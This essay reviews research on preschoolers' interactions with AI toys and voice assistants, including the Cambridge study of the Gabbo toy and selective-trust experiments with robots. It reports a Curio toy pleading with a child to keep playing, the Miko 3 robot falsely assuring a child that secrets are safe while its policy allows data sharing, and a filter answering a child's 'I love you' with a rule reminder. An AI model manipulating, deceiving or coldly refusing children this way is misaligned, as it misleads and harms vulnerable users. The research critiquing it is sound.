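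A child can also underrate one of a machine's abilities and overrate another. She might put less effort into repairing misunderstandings because she thinks the speaker is bad at hearing, yet still believe that it likes her, as many children in Xu's interviews did.

There is less evidence on whether children revise their expectations after failures. In the storytelling study, 80% of the children had used a voice assistant before, and 23% used one daily. They may have learned that correcting one is often pointless. But Li and colleagues did not report whether frequent users repaired misunderstandings less often, or whether children did so less often later in a session. A low rate of repair could come from experience or from an assumption children had before they ever spoke to a machine.

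Xu, He and colleagues (2024) came closer to observing a change by comparing an agent that responded to what children said with one that gave the same generic feedback whatever they said. Children answered both about equally often at first, but engaged more with the responsive one as the conversation continued. They might have concluded that the generic agent wasn't listening, or just found it dull.

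The youngest children may adapt less. *Young Children and Voice Search*, a research review, reports that four- and five-year-olds are more likely than three-year-olds to judge a technological source by their past experience with it.

Children can also learn only from failures they notice. A child who missed the mistake about the hat would have had no reason to expect less of GPT-4 the next time.

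## The AI soft toy Gabbo in London children's centres

Mishearing a child matters little when she is making up a story, but it may matter more when she is telling the machine how she feels. In spring 2025, Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson of the University of Cambridge observed 14 children aged three to five playing with Gabbo, a Curio soft toy that runs on a large language model. When one three-year-old told it, "I'm sad," Gabbo replied, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot," and asked what to talk about next.

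In *AI in the Early Years*, published in March 2026, Goodacre and Gibson worry that a child may confide in a toy like Gabbo and get no comfort from the toy or from an adult. Their observations are good evidence that Gabbo sometimes answered children badly, but much weaker evidence about how the children understood its answers. They can't show whether there were lasting effects.

### Fourteen children, a few minutes each

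The project focused on areas with high levels of disadvantage, according to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. The researchers filmed each child with Gabbo at a London children's centre, then interviewed the child and a parent. The children drew during the interview, which probably helped those who find an adult's questions hard to answer. The careers site AcademicJobs reports that each child played for 6 to 15 minutes. If so, the findings about play are based on 84 to 210 minutes of play in total.

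Goodacre and Gibson kept the study small so that they could look closely at each child's play. This is a sensible way to find out what kinds of thing go wrong, but it says little about how often they do. It can also miss things entirely. If a problem affects a share *p* of children, the chance that none of 14 children will meet it is

(1 − *p*)¹⁴

A problem that affects 19% of children still has about a 5% chance of not appearing in a group of 14. One possible example is a toy that pleads with a child to keep playing. None of the 14 children encountered this, according to Wired's *The New Wild West of AI Kids’ Toys* (2026), but testers from the American consumer group PIRG got such a reply from Grok, another of Curio's toys, when they said they wanted to leave.

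### "I'm sad" or "You're sad"?

Gabbo's cheerful reply to the sad three-year-old has at least three possible causes. One is that the toy misheard "I'm sad" as "you're sad", as Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* (2026) reports. This fits the reply, which makes sense as a denial that Gabbo is sad. But "I'm" and "you're" don't sound much alike, so this would be an odd mistake even for software that has trouble recognising three-year-olds' speech.

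Wired reports that when a parent told a child, "You're sad," the toy replied cheerfully, as if the remark were addressed to it. The two accounts could describe the same moment. Parents often repeat what a small child has just said, so perhaps the boy said "I'm sad", his parent said "You're sad", and Gabbo answered the parent. In that case, the speech recogniser may have transcribed every word correctly.

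The third possibility is that the software recognised the boy's words and the language model followed an instruction to stay cheerful. Curio's phone app logs conversations, so a log of the session might show which explanation is right.

Gabbo mistook parents' voices for the child's at other times too, probably because a transcript doesn't show who said what. Unless other software labels the speakers, the language model receives a mother's and son's words as if one person had said them all. The idea that Gabbo lacked such labels is a guess, but a study of older children with Curio's toys supports it. Dangol and colleagues report that when a girl they call Ivy asked the toy Grem whether it liked swimming, Grem called her Nina, the name of another girl in her group.

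This failure made it hard for the children to include other people, which *A super-duper awesome pet*, a paper on three- to five-year-olds' play with a generative AI toy, reports they wanted to do. Goodacre told Wired that it was "virtually impossible" for a child to bring a parent into the conversation with Gabbo effectively.

### Talking over the child

Gabbo did not respond to children's interruptions because its microphone did not register speech while the toy was talking. This may have been a simple way to stop the toy from answering its own voice, which a microphone beside a loudspeaker would pick up.

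Wired mentions that this disrupted a counting game. Gabbo might say "One! Now it's your turn, what comes next?" and miss the child's answer because she says "two" as soon as she hears "one". She then waits for "three" while the toy waits for "two", so both seem to have stopped playing.

Gabbo also cut children off when they paused in the middle of a thought (Restin, 2026, *Cambridge study suggests GenAI toys offer toddlers too little emotional support*). Vicky Pratt, whose three-year-old daughter took part, told The Independent that the toy would ask another question while her daughter was still answering the last one. Like a smart speaker, the toy probably treats silence as the end of a turn. If Curio made it wait longer, it would interrupt fewer children, but every reply would come later. A slow internet connection could also cause interruptions, if Gabbo's reply to a child's first few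 words arrives after she has started talking again.

Several children became visibly frustrated when Gabbo seemed not to be listening, while others carried on playing. Some later said they disliked being misunderstood. This suggests that those children expected the toy to listen, though they may not have thought it cared about them. The frustrated children had noticed that something was wrong, unlike a child who believes a machine's mistaken version of what she said.

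### The present that Gabbo couldn't open

In Restin's account, a three-year-old called Evie offered Gabbo an imaginary present. It replied, "I can't open the present," and changed the subject. When she tried to put it to bed, it said it never got tired. Other children asked it to hold a cushion or pretend to be asleep, and it said it couldn't.

Speech recognition probably worked here, since Gabbo's reply mentioned the present it was offered. The language model seems to have treated the offer as a request for a physical action and truthfully answered that it couldn't do that. Curio may have instructed the model to be honest about its abilities, but that is a guess.

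If so, Gabbo's honesty had a drawback. Goodacre thinks a toy should make clear that it is a computer and has no feelings, a duty she calls "relational integrity". "I can't open the present" is accurate for a machine without hands. But a child who holds out an imaginary present presumably knows there is nothing to open, so the reply ends her game without correcting any misunderstanding.

One pretend game did work, an imaginary spaceship race between Gabbo and a girl called Charlotte. Gabbo said "three", Charlotte said "two, one" and Gabbo finished with "blast off". Goodacre suggests that this game may have succeeded because the toy started it. A countdown is also easier because it needs no hands and the next words are always the same. A researcher could separate these explanations by having the toy offer an imaginary present and the child start a countdown.

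### "I love you"

A five-year-old told Gabbo, "I love you," and it replied, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." Gibson told Dezeen that safety restrictions are important but that this reply was perhaps "overcompensation".

The toy probably recognised her words. Restin attributes the reply to a filter on the OpenAI language model behind the toy. The wording supports this because it reads like a standard message to an adult customer. The word "love" may have triggered a rule meant to prevent romantic conversations, regardless of who was speaking. But the language model could also have written the reply itself while following an instruction about forbidden topics.

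A five-year-old is unlikely to understand "adhere to the guidelines provided". She might hear it as a rejection, or as grown-up words that mean nothing to her. Restin identifies the child as Charlotte, the girl in the spaceship race, and says that she really liked the toy and drew a picture of it dancing. The reply evidently didn't put her off Gabbo, but it may still have hurt her at the time.

### From a wrong answer to lasting harm

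Goodacre warns that children may start telling toys about their feelings, "perhaps instead of sharing them with a grown-up". The strongest version of the worry is that this does lasting damage. Here are its premises, with the evidence from the Cambridge sessions:

| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. A child tells the toy how she feels | Observed |
| 2. The toy answers wrongly | Observed |
| 3. She takes the answer as coming from someone who understood her | Conjecture |
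| 4. No adult steps in | Conjecture, since adults were present |
| 5. She suffers lasting harm | Conjecture |

The evidence only partly supports the first premise. Children told Gabbo about sadness and love, but adults were present. A child who says "I'm sad" in a room with her mother and a toy may be talking to either or both. Nobody observed a child choosing to tell Gabbo something she was keeping from her parents.

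The third premise is the hardest to test. Goodacre and Gibson say that the "happy little bot" reply may have signalled to the boy that his sadness was unimportant. It would have done so if he thought Gabbo had understood him and didn't care, but not if he thought it hadn't heard him. He might also have found the reply silly. Many preschoolers in Xu's interviews said that a smart speaker listens and has feelings, so a three-year-old could believe that Gabbo had understood him and didn't care. But the children who became frustrated because Gabbo seemed not to be listening were probably closer to thinking that it hadn't heard them.

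The worry doesn't depend entirely on this premise. A child who tells only the toy about a bad day gets no comfort if it misunderstands her, whatever she thinks of its reply. But this version of the worry depends more heavily on the fourth premise, that she doesn't then tell an adult. In the sessions, a parent was there to respond. If the two accounts of the sad child describe the same incident, Gabbo interrupted a parent who was already responding to him, so it didn't replace an adult's comfort. Pratt said she would "definitely not" leave her daughter alone with such a toy. Other parents may well do so, because a toy that occupies a child is most useful when the parent is busy.

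A rough calculation shows how much depends on these unknowns. Suppose a child mentions a feeling to her toy once a week. If the toy answers wrongly half the time, she takes half of those answers seriously, and no adult corrects the toy half the time, all three happen in one conversation out of eight, or six to seven times a year. Busy adults probably brush a child off more often than that, but a child who mentions a feeling to the toy every day would have about 45 such conversations a year. The three chances are also probably not independent. A child with few adults to talk to may confide in the toy more often and be less likely to have anyone correct it.

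There is almost no evidence on the fifth premise. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* began with 346 search results and found seven studies of toys for children aged five and under. The studies contained little or no evidence about effects on education, development, mental health or privacy. *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026) reports that all seven appeared between 2019 and 2022, so they predate the spread of toys like Gabbo. Gibson told The Independent that "we just don't know" what such relationships mean at this age. She urges caution because children under five are laying the foundations of their social and emotional development, so a mistake could be serious. That is a reason to do the research soon, but it isn't evidence that the toys cause harm.

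### Kurian's "empathy gap"

In a 2024 paper called *No, Alexa, no!*, the education researcher Nomisha Kurian argued more generally that large language models have an "empathy gap". They produce fluent, friendly language but can respond poorly to the emotional and unpredictable parts of a conversation. She considered children especially at risk because they are more likely than adults to treat a chatbot as a human-like confidant, and its friendly tone encourages them to reveal things it can't handle.

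This could explain why the first two premises would often both be true. A toy that sounded cold or mechanical might respond to children's feelings just as badly, but fewer children would tell it how they felt.

The Gabbo recordings fit Kurian's warning better than her explanation. If the toy misheard "I'm sad" or answered the wrong person, the exchange doesn't show how the language model would respond to the boy's sadness. A model given those words as text, along with the fact that the speaker was three, would probably have produced a kind reply. The reply to "I love you" may also have come from a safety rule rather than the model's difficulty with affection. The child gets a poor answer either way, but the cause affects what better technology could fix. More accurate speech recognition and a less clumsy filter could remove both failures without making the toy care about the child.

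### Loving a toy that can't love back

Many parents and educators worried about "parasocial" relationships, or one-sided bonds like the one a fan may have with a television character. The children gave them some reason to worry by hugging and kissing Gabbo, and some said they loved it. One boy called it his friend, and another child suggested playing hide-and-seek with it. An early years practitioner described the danger as a toy that children "think loves them back, but doesn't".

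Goodacre stressed that the affection might reflect vivid imaginations, and offering to play hide-and-seek with a soft toy that can't walk looks a lot like pretence. The researchers also saw the children only briefly with a new toy. Showing an attachment would require evidence over weeks, such as a child looking for the toy when she is upset.

A child has to imagine a teddy bear's side of the friendship, so she decides what it feels, and few people worry that it doesn't love her back. A generative AI toy can tell her that it is her friend, and Goodacre says that such toys often do. Children who are still learning what friendship means may take this as fact. PIRG found a particularly bad example in Miko 3, a robot whose maker says it designs its products for ages five to ten. When a tester asked whether it would repeat what it heard, the robot said, "Your secrets are safe with me," but the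 company's privacy policies allow it to share data with third parties. A child who believed the robot would have misplaced her social trust, even if every fact it told her was true.

An essay from Brookings describes another possible drawback. Children learn from dealing with friends who get tired, want a turn or have hurt feelings. A conversational agent has no such needs, so they never have to comfort it or make up with it. This would matter much more if time with the toy replaced time with other people than if it replaced television, but nobody seems to have measured which happens with preschoolers.

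Better technology could make children more likely to become attached to these toys. R.J. Cross of PIRG distinguishes toys that malfunction from toys that work so well that they can act as a child's best friend. A toy that detected "I'm sad" and responded warmly would remove the second premise of the wellbeing argument, but it would give a child a better reason to confide in it next time.

### What practitioners and parents hope for

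The Cambridge team also surveyed early years practitioners and held focus groups and workshops with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities. Most parents and educators thought AI toys could help children develop communication skills. One parent said, "If it's sold, I want to buy it." But *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, a paper on a consultation with the early years sector, found that people who saw a possible role for the toys in language learning thought friendship was not an appropriate role. They also worried that only families who could afford the toys would benefit.

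The study didn't measure language learning, so these are only hopes. Xu's picture-book experiment, in which children understood a story about as well with a smart speaker as with a person, gives them some indirect support. But that speaker asked questions that researchers had written about a fixed story, while Gabbo has to follow whatever the child wants to talk about. A toy that interrupts when a child pauses also gives her the least practice with long or difficult answers. One parent feared that long-term use of such a toy would change how her child spoke.

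In the survey, 69% of practitioners said the sector needed more guidance, and nearly half didn't know where to find reliable information about AI safety for young children. AcademicJobs puts the number of respondents at 39, so these would be about 27 and 19 people. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the true share wanting guidance could be from about 54% to 81%. The figures suggest that many practitioners feel unprepared, but they don't measure whether the toys help or harm children.

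Curio told Wired that child safety guides its product development and that it welcomes independent research. It said its technology continues to improve on misunderstandings and limits in imaginative play. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that Gabbo often misunderstood children, and the toy Goodacre and Gibson tested in spring 2025 may already be out of date. But the answer doesn't address one-sided attachment, which better technology could increase. Some of the problems also lasted at least several months. When Dangol and colleagues tested Curio's toys in October 2025, one of them still talked over children who tried to interrupt it.

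### Older children who turned on the toys

The eight children in that study, aged six to eleven, reacted much more fiercely than the preschoolers in London. Schlosser (2026) writes in *Kids go from curious to frustrated playing with AI-stuffed toys* that they went "from curious to frustrated to outright hostile".

The children began by getting to know the toys, asking about names, birthdays and favourite foods. They squealed when one toy said its favourite number was seven, and Ivy hugged it. She also asked Gabbo for its phone number and was disappointed that it had none, because she wanted it to be able to talk to them at any time.

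The children then tested the toys. A boy called Joon asked for "5.2 sixtillion to the power of 5" and cheered when the toy didn't understand. Another, Logan, found it "weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12". Elias told his toy that he was smarter than it was, and it agreed that he was really smart. He called it fake. He also said that he was in college and the toy was in pre-K, the American school year for four-year-olds, and the toy cheerfully suggested having some fun in pre-K. Other children called the toys ugly or dumb and joked about throwing one in the ocean. When Joon talked about killing Grok, the toy misheard this as something about killing rocks and carried on playing.

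Dangol and colleagues think the toys' unfailing friendliness encouraged this, because insults had no consequences. That is plausible, but the study didn't compare them with a toy that objected. The insults also don't show that the children had stopped thinking of the toys as social beings. In a comic, Joon put Grok in "timeout" because it "did not listen". Joon may have been joking, but the punishment makes most sense if Grok could have listened and chose not to.

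Preschoolers may not respond in the same way. No child in the study was under six, and some of the behaviour depends on abilities that younger children lack. A four-year-old can't catch a toy out with long division, because she doesn't know the answer herself. Teasing someone for being in pre-K also works only if the child doing the teasing has already finished it.

The settings also differed. The older children played in groups of two or three, where a rude joke could make a friend laugh. They belonged to a regular design group, and the researchers invited them to say what they disliked about the toys. They had two sessions, each with 45 minutes for play and design activities. The London children had a parent nearby and, if AcademicJobs is right, no more than 15 minutes. With more time and a friend beside them, some might have insulted Gabbo too.

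The researchers also gave the older children unfinished comics about imaginary failures by toys. In one, a toy repeated a child's secret to the family. Elias drew himself throwing the toy in the bin, while Ivy thought it should apologise and decided not to tell it any more secrets. In another, a toy called an upset child a cry baby, and Sofia had the child confront the toy and then ask her sister for help.

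In Sofia's ending, her character turns to a person when the toy fails her, which is the opposite of the fourth premise in the wellbeing argument. Nobody has asked three- to five-year-olds to finish the same story. The evidence about the machines transfers more easily between the two studies than the evidence about the children, because a toy that can't hear while it is talking will miss an interruption from a child of four or ten.

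## Robots and voice assistants as sources of facts: whom young children believe

Children tell toys like Gabbo how they feel, but they also ask machines how freezers work and whether unicorns exist, and must decide whether to believe the answers. Three-year-olds already prefer to learn from a robot that has been right over one that has been wrong. By five, many will accept a new word from an accurate robot rather than an inaccurate person. These findings concern machines that get facts wrong. It is much less clear whether children also doubt the facts given by a machine that mishears them, since it might have answered correctly if it had heard the question.

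### One trial, step by step

Psychologists often measure epistemic trust with a selective-trust experiment, in which a child hears two sources disagree and chooses between them. Kimberly Brink and Henry Wellman ran one with 60 three-year-olds, according to Young (2020) in *What makes a good robot teacher?* The children watched videos of two small humanoid Nao robots, one purple and one orange, with a woman sitting between them. Here is how it went for a child whose purple robot was the accurate one:

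1. The woman asks the robots to name things the child already knows, such as a hairbrush and a teddy bear. The purple robot gets them all right and the orange robot gets them all wrong.
2. The child sees an unfamiliar object, such as a blobby piece of plastic. The researcher asks which robot she would ask for its name.
3. Both robots name the object, whichever one she picked. The purple robot says "gobi" and the orange robot says "danu".
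4. The researcher asks the child which name is right.

The names are invented, so the child can't know the answer. If she says "gobi", she may be relying on the purple robot's record, guessing, or favouring purple because she likes it. A guess has a 1 in 2 chance of matching the accurate robot at step 2, and again at step 4. A child who guessed for four such objects would match the accurate robot every time in only 1 case out of 16. Brink and Wellman also varied which colour of robot was accurate, so a general liking for purple would cancel out.

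The method measures relative trust. A child who doubts both robots still has to pick a name, so her choice shows only which robot she believes more.

### An accurate robot or an inaccurate person

In Brink and Wellman's study, three-year-olds preferred to learn from the accurate robot. Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *People Do Not Always Know Best*, gave children a harder choice, between a robot that had been right and a person who had been wrong. Three-year-olds showed no preference between the robot's new word and the person's, but five-year-olds were much more likely to choose the robot's, according to Technology Decisions' *Competent robots preferred to incompetent human teachers*. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the humanoid Nao with Cozmo, a small truck-shaped robot, so the five-year-olds' preference didn't depend on the robot looking human.

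The even split among three-year-olds doesn't show that they missed the person's mistakes. They may have noticed the mistakes but still felt that a person was a better source than a robot. A study by Li and Yow (2023) supports this explanation. They tested 120 Singaporean children aged three to five, and each child met only one informant, a robot or a human, who named things like a ball or a book correctly or incorrectly. Children trusted accurate informants more, whether human or robot, according to Neuroscience News' *Kids’ Trust in Robots vs Humans*. But the younger children trusted an inaccurate human more than an inaccurate robot, and the older ones did not. The dividing line was the median age of 4.58 years, or about four years and seven months, according to the blog post *Do Children Learn Effectively From Robots?*

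If the children were spread evenly, each combination of age group, informant and accuracy had only about 15 children, so the exact age at which this changes is uncertain. Li suggests in a university press release, Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, that children give more weight to reliability as they get older. *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, a 2026 conference poster by Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, reports a similar change when the informants gestured instead of speaking. Three-year-olds hesitated to side with a competent robot over an incompetent human, while five-year-olds chose based on accuracy. Baumann worked on both studies, so the poster is not fully independent support.

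Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024) showed videos of a human and a robot naming objects to 111 children aged three to six. The children generally preferred whichever had been reliable, but when both had been reliable, they leaned towards the robot. They might have found the robot more interesting, or assumed that robots know a lot.

### How many wrong answers it takes

In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) had 168 children aged four to seven play an online guessing game to see how quickly trust falls. Half had a Nao robot as their partner, and half had a woman. In each of eight rounds, the partner suggested one of three names for a strange object, then the child guessed. A child who ignored the partner would match its suggestion a third of the time by chance.

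The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After each wrong suggestion, it admitted its mistake, admitted it and apologised, or boasted of having told the child the wrong name. The two kinds of partner and three reactions made six groups of 28 children.

| Round | The partner's record so far | Children who followed the partner |
|---|---|---:|
| 1 | None | 61–62% |
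| 6 | Five rounds, one wrong | 57–68% |
| 7 | Six rounds, two wrong | 7–43% |
| 8 | Seven rounds, three wrong | 11–25% |

The children followed an unknown robot's suggestions about as often as an unknown person's, and nearly twice as often as they would have by guessing. One mistake made little difference. After two mistakes, most groups followed the suggestions about as often as they would have by guessing, and children with the boastful woman mostly avoided hers.

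Older children trusted their partners less overall. They were more forgiving of a robot that apologised than of a woman who gave the same apology, while younger children treated the two similarly. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that older children may hear a person's apology as mere politeness but take a robot's as sincere, since they don't expect machines to follow rules of politeness.

In *Shall I Trust You?*, Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020) studied how preschool and school-age children gained, lost and regained trust in a robot or human partner while playing in person. They also found no substantial overall difference between robot and human partners. Children thus seem to judge a robot's mistakes roughly as they judge a person's, although the youngest children in Singapore were more patient with people.

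### Asking Alexa and believing Alexa

Voice assistants have no face or gestures, but children have often heard them answer questions at home. In *Children prefer to learn from smart devices*, Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues introduced 30 children aged five to six to an Amazon Echo and to a woman called Sami. The children saw pictures of three obscure animals and chose whether to ask the Echo or Sami where each one lived. The Echo and Sami then gave different answers. For the tarsier, a small furry animal with huge eyes, the Echo said the Philippines and Asia, and Sami said Alaska and Antarctica.

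The children significantly preferred to ask the Echo but showed no significant preference for its answers. We estimate from the statistical model that a typical child asked the Echo about 70% of the time and believed it about 60% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for belief runs from roughly 47% to 73%, so the study can't rule out a fairly strong tendency to believe the Echo. The children may also have felt awkward about contradicting Sami, who was in the room.

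Still, children who ask a machine a question don't necessarily believe its answer, since they may ask the Echo because talking to it is fun. Much older children show a similar difference between choosing a source and trusting it. In *Children’s learning preferences for platforms and human informants*, Goldstein, Gattei and Calero (2026) asked 123 fourth- and fifth-graders how they would learn about earthquakes and about "blickets", a made-up word. The children chose non-human sources, mostly digital ones, 74% of the time. But those who chose a person rated that person's answers as more trustworthy (6.1 out of 7) than the others rated the answers of their device or book (5.1).

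#### Do preschoolers prefer people or devices?

The evidence conflicts on whether young children would rather learn facts from people or machines. Goldstein and colleagues cite research in which four- and five-year-olds preferred humans to voice assistants. This appears to be the 2022 study by Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, which also found that seven- and eight-year-olds were more likely than the younger children to take factual questions to the voice assistant.

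Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, found that even four- to six-year-olds preferred to ask a voice assistant, rather than a person, science questions such as how fish breathe underwater. The person was "a child just like you" in one experiment, with 143 children, and a teacher in another, with 167 children. In both experiments, the children also preferred the assistant's explanations.

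The comparison favoured the assistant because each child answered about whichever of Alexa, Siri and Google Home she knew best, while the teacher was a generic picture. Some four-year-olds had probably never had a classroom teacher, which could be why six-year-olds chose the teacher more often than four-year-olds did. The experimenter also read out all the explanations and asked which one the child liked, and a child can like Siri's answer without thinking it is true.

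#### Empty explanations

In each pair of explanations, one was circular, meaning that it only restated the question. For example, the circular explanation of how fish breathe was that they breathe underwater and don't live on land. The other explanation mentioned gills and oxygen.

Haber and colleagues conclude that children seem to ignore the quality of a voice assistant's explanations but notice the quality of a teacher's. Part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. They split the children into those who preferred the assistant and those who preferred the teacher, then tested each group separately for an effect of quality. This can make a single effect look like two different ones. Suppose the results had been:

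| | Assistant gives the better explanation | Teacher gives the better explanation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prefer the assistant's | 68 | 57 |
| Prefer the teacher's | 12 | 30 |

In this invented example, support for the assistant falls from 85% to about 66% when the teacher has the better explanation, so the quality of the explanation clearly matters. But if we test each row separately, the difference between 68 and 57 could easily be chance, while the difference between 12 and 30 probably isn't. We would then wrongly conclude that children judged only the teacher on quality.

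The children's ratings are better evidence of leniency. Children still tended to call the assistant very good at explaining when its explanations were circular, but were evenly divided about the teacher when hers were. However, when asked directly who was better at answering science questions, children no longer favoured the assistant if the teacher had given the better explanations. So four- to six-year-olds may be easier on a voice assistant than on a teacher, but they still take into account what it says.

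### Facts by seven, and privacy by eleven

In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (November 2026), the psychologists Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman summarise the current evidence and write that by age seven, children often prefer technological sources to people, including teachers and friends, for information about science, current events and even the future. Their preference for technology when they want predictions suggests that some children overestimate how much information devices have, although they may simply have heard a device such as Alexa forecast the weather.

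Seven-year-olds are well past preschool age, and preferring a source is weaker than trusting it completely. But the finding suggests that the mixed results at ages four to six may be part of a shift towards devices as children get older.

A child can also trust a device with information about herself. Girouard and Gelman taught adults and participants aged four to seventeen how location trackers work, and made sure they understood that someone could use a computer to see where a tracked backpack or dog was. They then asked whether it was acceptable to track someone else's belongings. Children younger than about eleven thought almost entirely about finding lost things and expressed no unease. Adults consistently objected, often citing invasion of privacy or stalking.

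The children's lack of concern can't come entirely from thinking about lost dogs, because Girouard and Gelman found similar results when a stranger looked at someone's photos online, which did the owner no good. Children often held the owner responsible, as in "Well if they put it there then they know". They also knew that a person could see the location and still weren't worried, so a four-year-old might accept a tracker without thinking of it as a loyal friend or having any social trust in it.

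Haber and colleagues summarise research in which children used voice assistants more for factual questions than for personal ones. A child may therefore realise that Alexa is a poor source on what her best friend likes to eat, but not mind a device recording where that friend goes.

### Does crediting a machine with a mind make children believe it?

Brink and Wellman asked the three-year-olds in their study how much the robots could think and choose for themselves, and how much they could feel things like pain and fear. Children who credited the robots with more thinking and choosing were more likely to favour the accurate one. These children were therefore more selective about which robot to believe, rather than more gullible.

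They then tested 47 other three-year-olds with two faceless machines that looked a bit like plastic sea urchins and spoke in the same robotic voice when someone pulled a string. The children recognised which machine had been accurate but did not consistently trust it afterwards. How much mind they attributed to the machines made no difference.

Perhaps three-year-olds keep track of errors by any source but treat them as a reason for distrust only when the source seems to think. But the machines also differed from the robots in that they did not talk with the woman and spoke only when someone pulled the string. Either difference might have made them seem less like teachers.

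Flanagan and colleagues did not find that four- to seven-year-olds who thought the robot had more of a mind trusted it more overall. This doesn't necessarily contradict Brink and Wellman. If believing that a robot has a mind makes children pay more attention to its accuracy, those children should trust it more while it is right and less once it is wrong. These effects could cancel out in a measure of overall trust.

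Children who thought the robot knew the answers to many questions trusted it more. Flanagan and colleagues asked about this only after the game, so some children may have decided the robot was knowledgeable because following it had worked. Still, it makes sense that believing a source would depend more on whether it seems to know things than on whether it seems to have feelings.

*The Minds That Matter* (Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, 2025) directly tested whether being told that a robot has a mind affects how much children want to learn from it. The researchers told six- to nine-year-olds that one robot could "understand things with its mind", another could feel things in its heart, a third could feel things in its body, and a fourth could do none of these. 95 children rated how much they would like to learn from each robot on a scale from 0 to 3. On average, they gave the robot with a mind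 2.25 and the robot with none of these abilities 1.27. These results don't apply directly to preschoolers, who are younger than the children in the study.

When two robots gave different names for an object, only children aged about seven and a half and older preferred the names given by the robot with a mind to those given by the robot with a heart. Younger children evidently didn't see the ability to understand as a special reason to believe a robot, at least when the alternative was a robot with feelings. The test did not include the robot without any abilities.

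#### A robot that seems to listen

*Young children treat robots as informants* (Breazeal, Harris and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing attentiveness. At a preschool near Boston, 17 children aged three to five met a green and a yellow furry robot, each controlled by a hidden operator. One robot looked at whoever was speaking and glanced at the objects they were discussing. The other looked at the child when talking, but otherwise looked in random directions. To keep the amount of movement similar, the researchers had it replay the attentive robot's actions from the previous session at random times.

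The child told both robots about her favourite toy animal, and the robots told her about theirs. The experimenter then showed her an unfamiliar animal and asked which robot they should ask for its name. One robot called it a "capy" and the other a "poba". Children more often asked the attentive robot and more often believed it, according to the MIT Media Lab project page *Learning with Social Robots*.

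Neither robot had made a mistake, so the children could not choose between them on past accuracy. Their choices suggest that attentiveness can increase epistemic trust as well as social trust. Relying on attentiveness is reasonable with people, because someone who isn't following the conversation may be talking about a different animal. It can be misleading with a robot, because software can turn the robot's head towards a speaker without recognising a word she says.

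The evidence is only suggestive, because each child made one choice of whom to ask and one of whom to believe. With 17 children, at least 13 would have to choose the same robot for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

### Being wrong and failing to understand

A factual error and a failure to understand can both leave a child with a wrong answer. Suppose a four-year-old asks a speaker, "What do seals eat?" Here are some possible replies:

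| What the speaker transcribes | Reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "What do seals eat?" | "Mostly fish and squid." | Correct answer |
| "What do seals eat?" | "Mostly seaweed." | Factual error |
| "What do eels eat?" | "Small fish, crabs and worms." | Correct answer to another question |
| "What are seats?" | "Seats are things people sit on." | Obvious misunderstanding |

The child can probably tell that the reply about seats is a mistake. But she can't tell that the reply about eels is wrong unless she already knows what seals eat or the speaker mentions eels. Otherwise, she would believe something false about seals, even though what the speaker said was true of eels.

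If a child notices that a speaker has misunderstood her, it is unclear how much she should doubt the speaker's facts. A grandfather who is hard of hearing may know a lot about seals. His odd answers give her a reason to check that he heard the question, but little reason to doubt what he says when he has heard it correctly.

Most of the experiments above tested what happens when a machine is wrong. The robots misnamed hairbrushes and balls, or suggested names that lost a game. Geiskkovitch, Thiessen and colleagues also tested wrong information with three- to five-year-olds in *What Thats Not a Chair!*, where they distinguish robots that give nonsensical information from those with mechanical malfunctions. Breazeal and colleagues tested a robot that seemed inattentive, but it didn't misunderstand anything the children told it.

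None of these experiments tested whether a machine that mishears a child loses credibility on facts. Some researchers deliberately avoided mishearing. Wojcik and colleagues had the experimenter ask the Echo the questions because the device was unreliable at understanding speech. Flanagan and colleagues used recorded videos of the robot, and the children in Haber's experiments never spoke to a voice assistant. These choices made the studies easier to interpret, but they also meant that the children judged machines that misheard less often than the ones they have at home.

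Other research provides a few hints about whether children trust a machine less after it fails to understand them. The few three- and four-year-olds who rated Alexa in Druga's study may have thought it was not very smart because it kept failing to understand them. The five- and six-year-olds who withdrew from the voice assistant Sila after staged misunderstandings may have stopped trusting it, or may only have found it tiresome. The eight- to ten-year-olds whose robot failed to understand them three times did not rate it as significantly less trustworthy, but such ratings don't measure whether children believe the facts a robot tells them.

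Researchers could answer the question with a small change to the selective-trust method. Both robots would name familiar objects correctly, but one would repeatedly mishear the child's simple requests, for example by talking about bread when she asked for something red. An adult would then ask both robots to name a new object, speaking clearly enough that neither could mishear. If children avoided the robot that had misheard them, they would be treating poor hearing as a sign of poor knowledge.

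### Believing a false answer or giving up on a useful source

Children's ability to avoid inaccurate sources protects them less at home than in an experiment. A three-year-old can tell that a robot has misnamed a hairbrush because she knows what a hairbrush is. In Flanagan's game, a bell or buzzer signaled after every round whether children had guessed correctly. But children mostly ask Alexa about things they don't know, and they get no such signal when the answer is false.

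Suppose a device gives wrong answers to 20% of a girl's questions, and she can check one answer in ten. If errors are equally common among the answers she can check, she will catch one error in every 50 questions on average. In Flanagan's experiment, trust fell sharply only after two errors in a row. At home, she might ask a hundred questions before noticing a second error, and by then she may have forgotten the first.

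A friendly, fluent voice may make this worse. *Honest machines?*, a review of research on children's trust in technology, reports that young children are highly susceptible to design features that suggest a human-like social partner. Looking attentive seemed to make a robot more believable in the Breazeal experiment, so a toy that looks at a child could seem more believable to her even when it mishears her.

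The opposite mistake is to dismiss everything a machine says because it hears badly. Let *h* be the chance that a speaker transcribes a child's question correctly, and *c* the chance that it gives the right answer when it does. If we ignore lucky answers to misheard questions, the chance of a correct answer is

*h* × *c*

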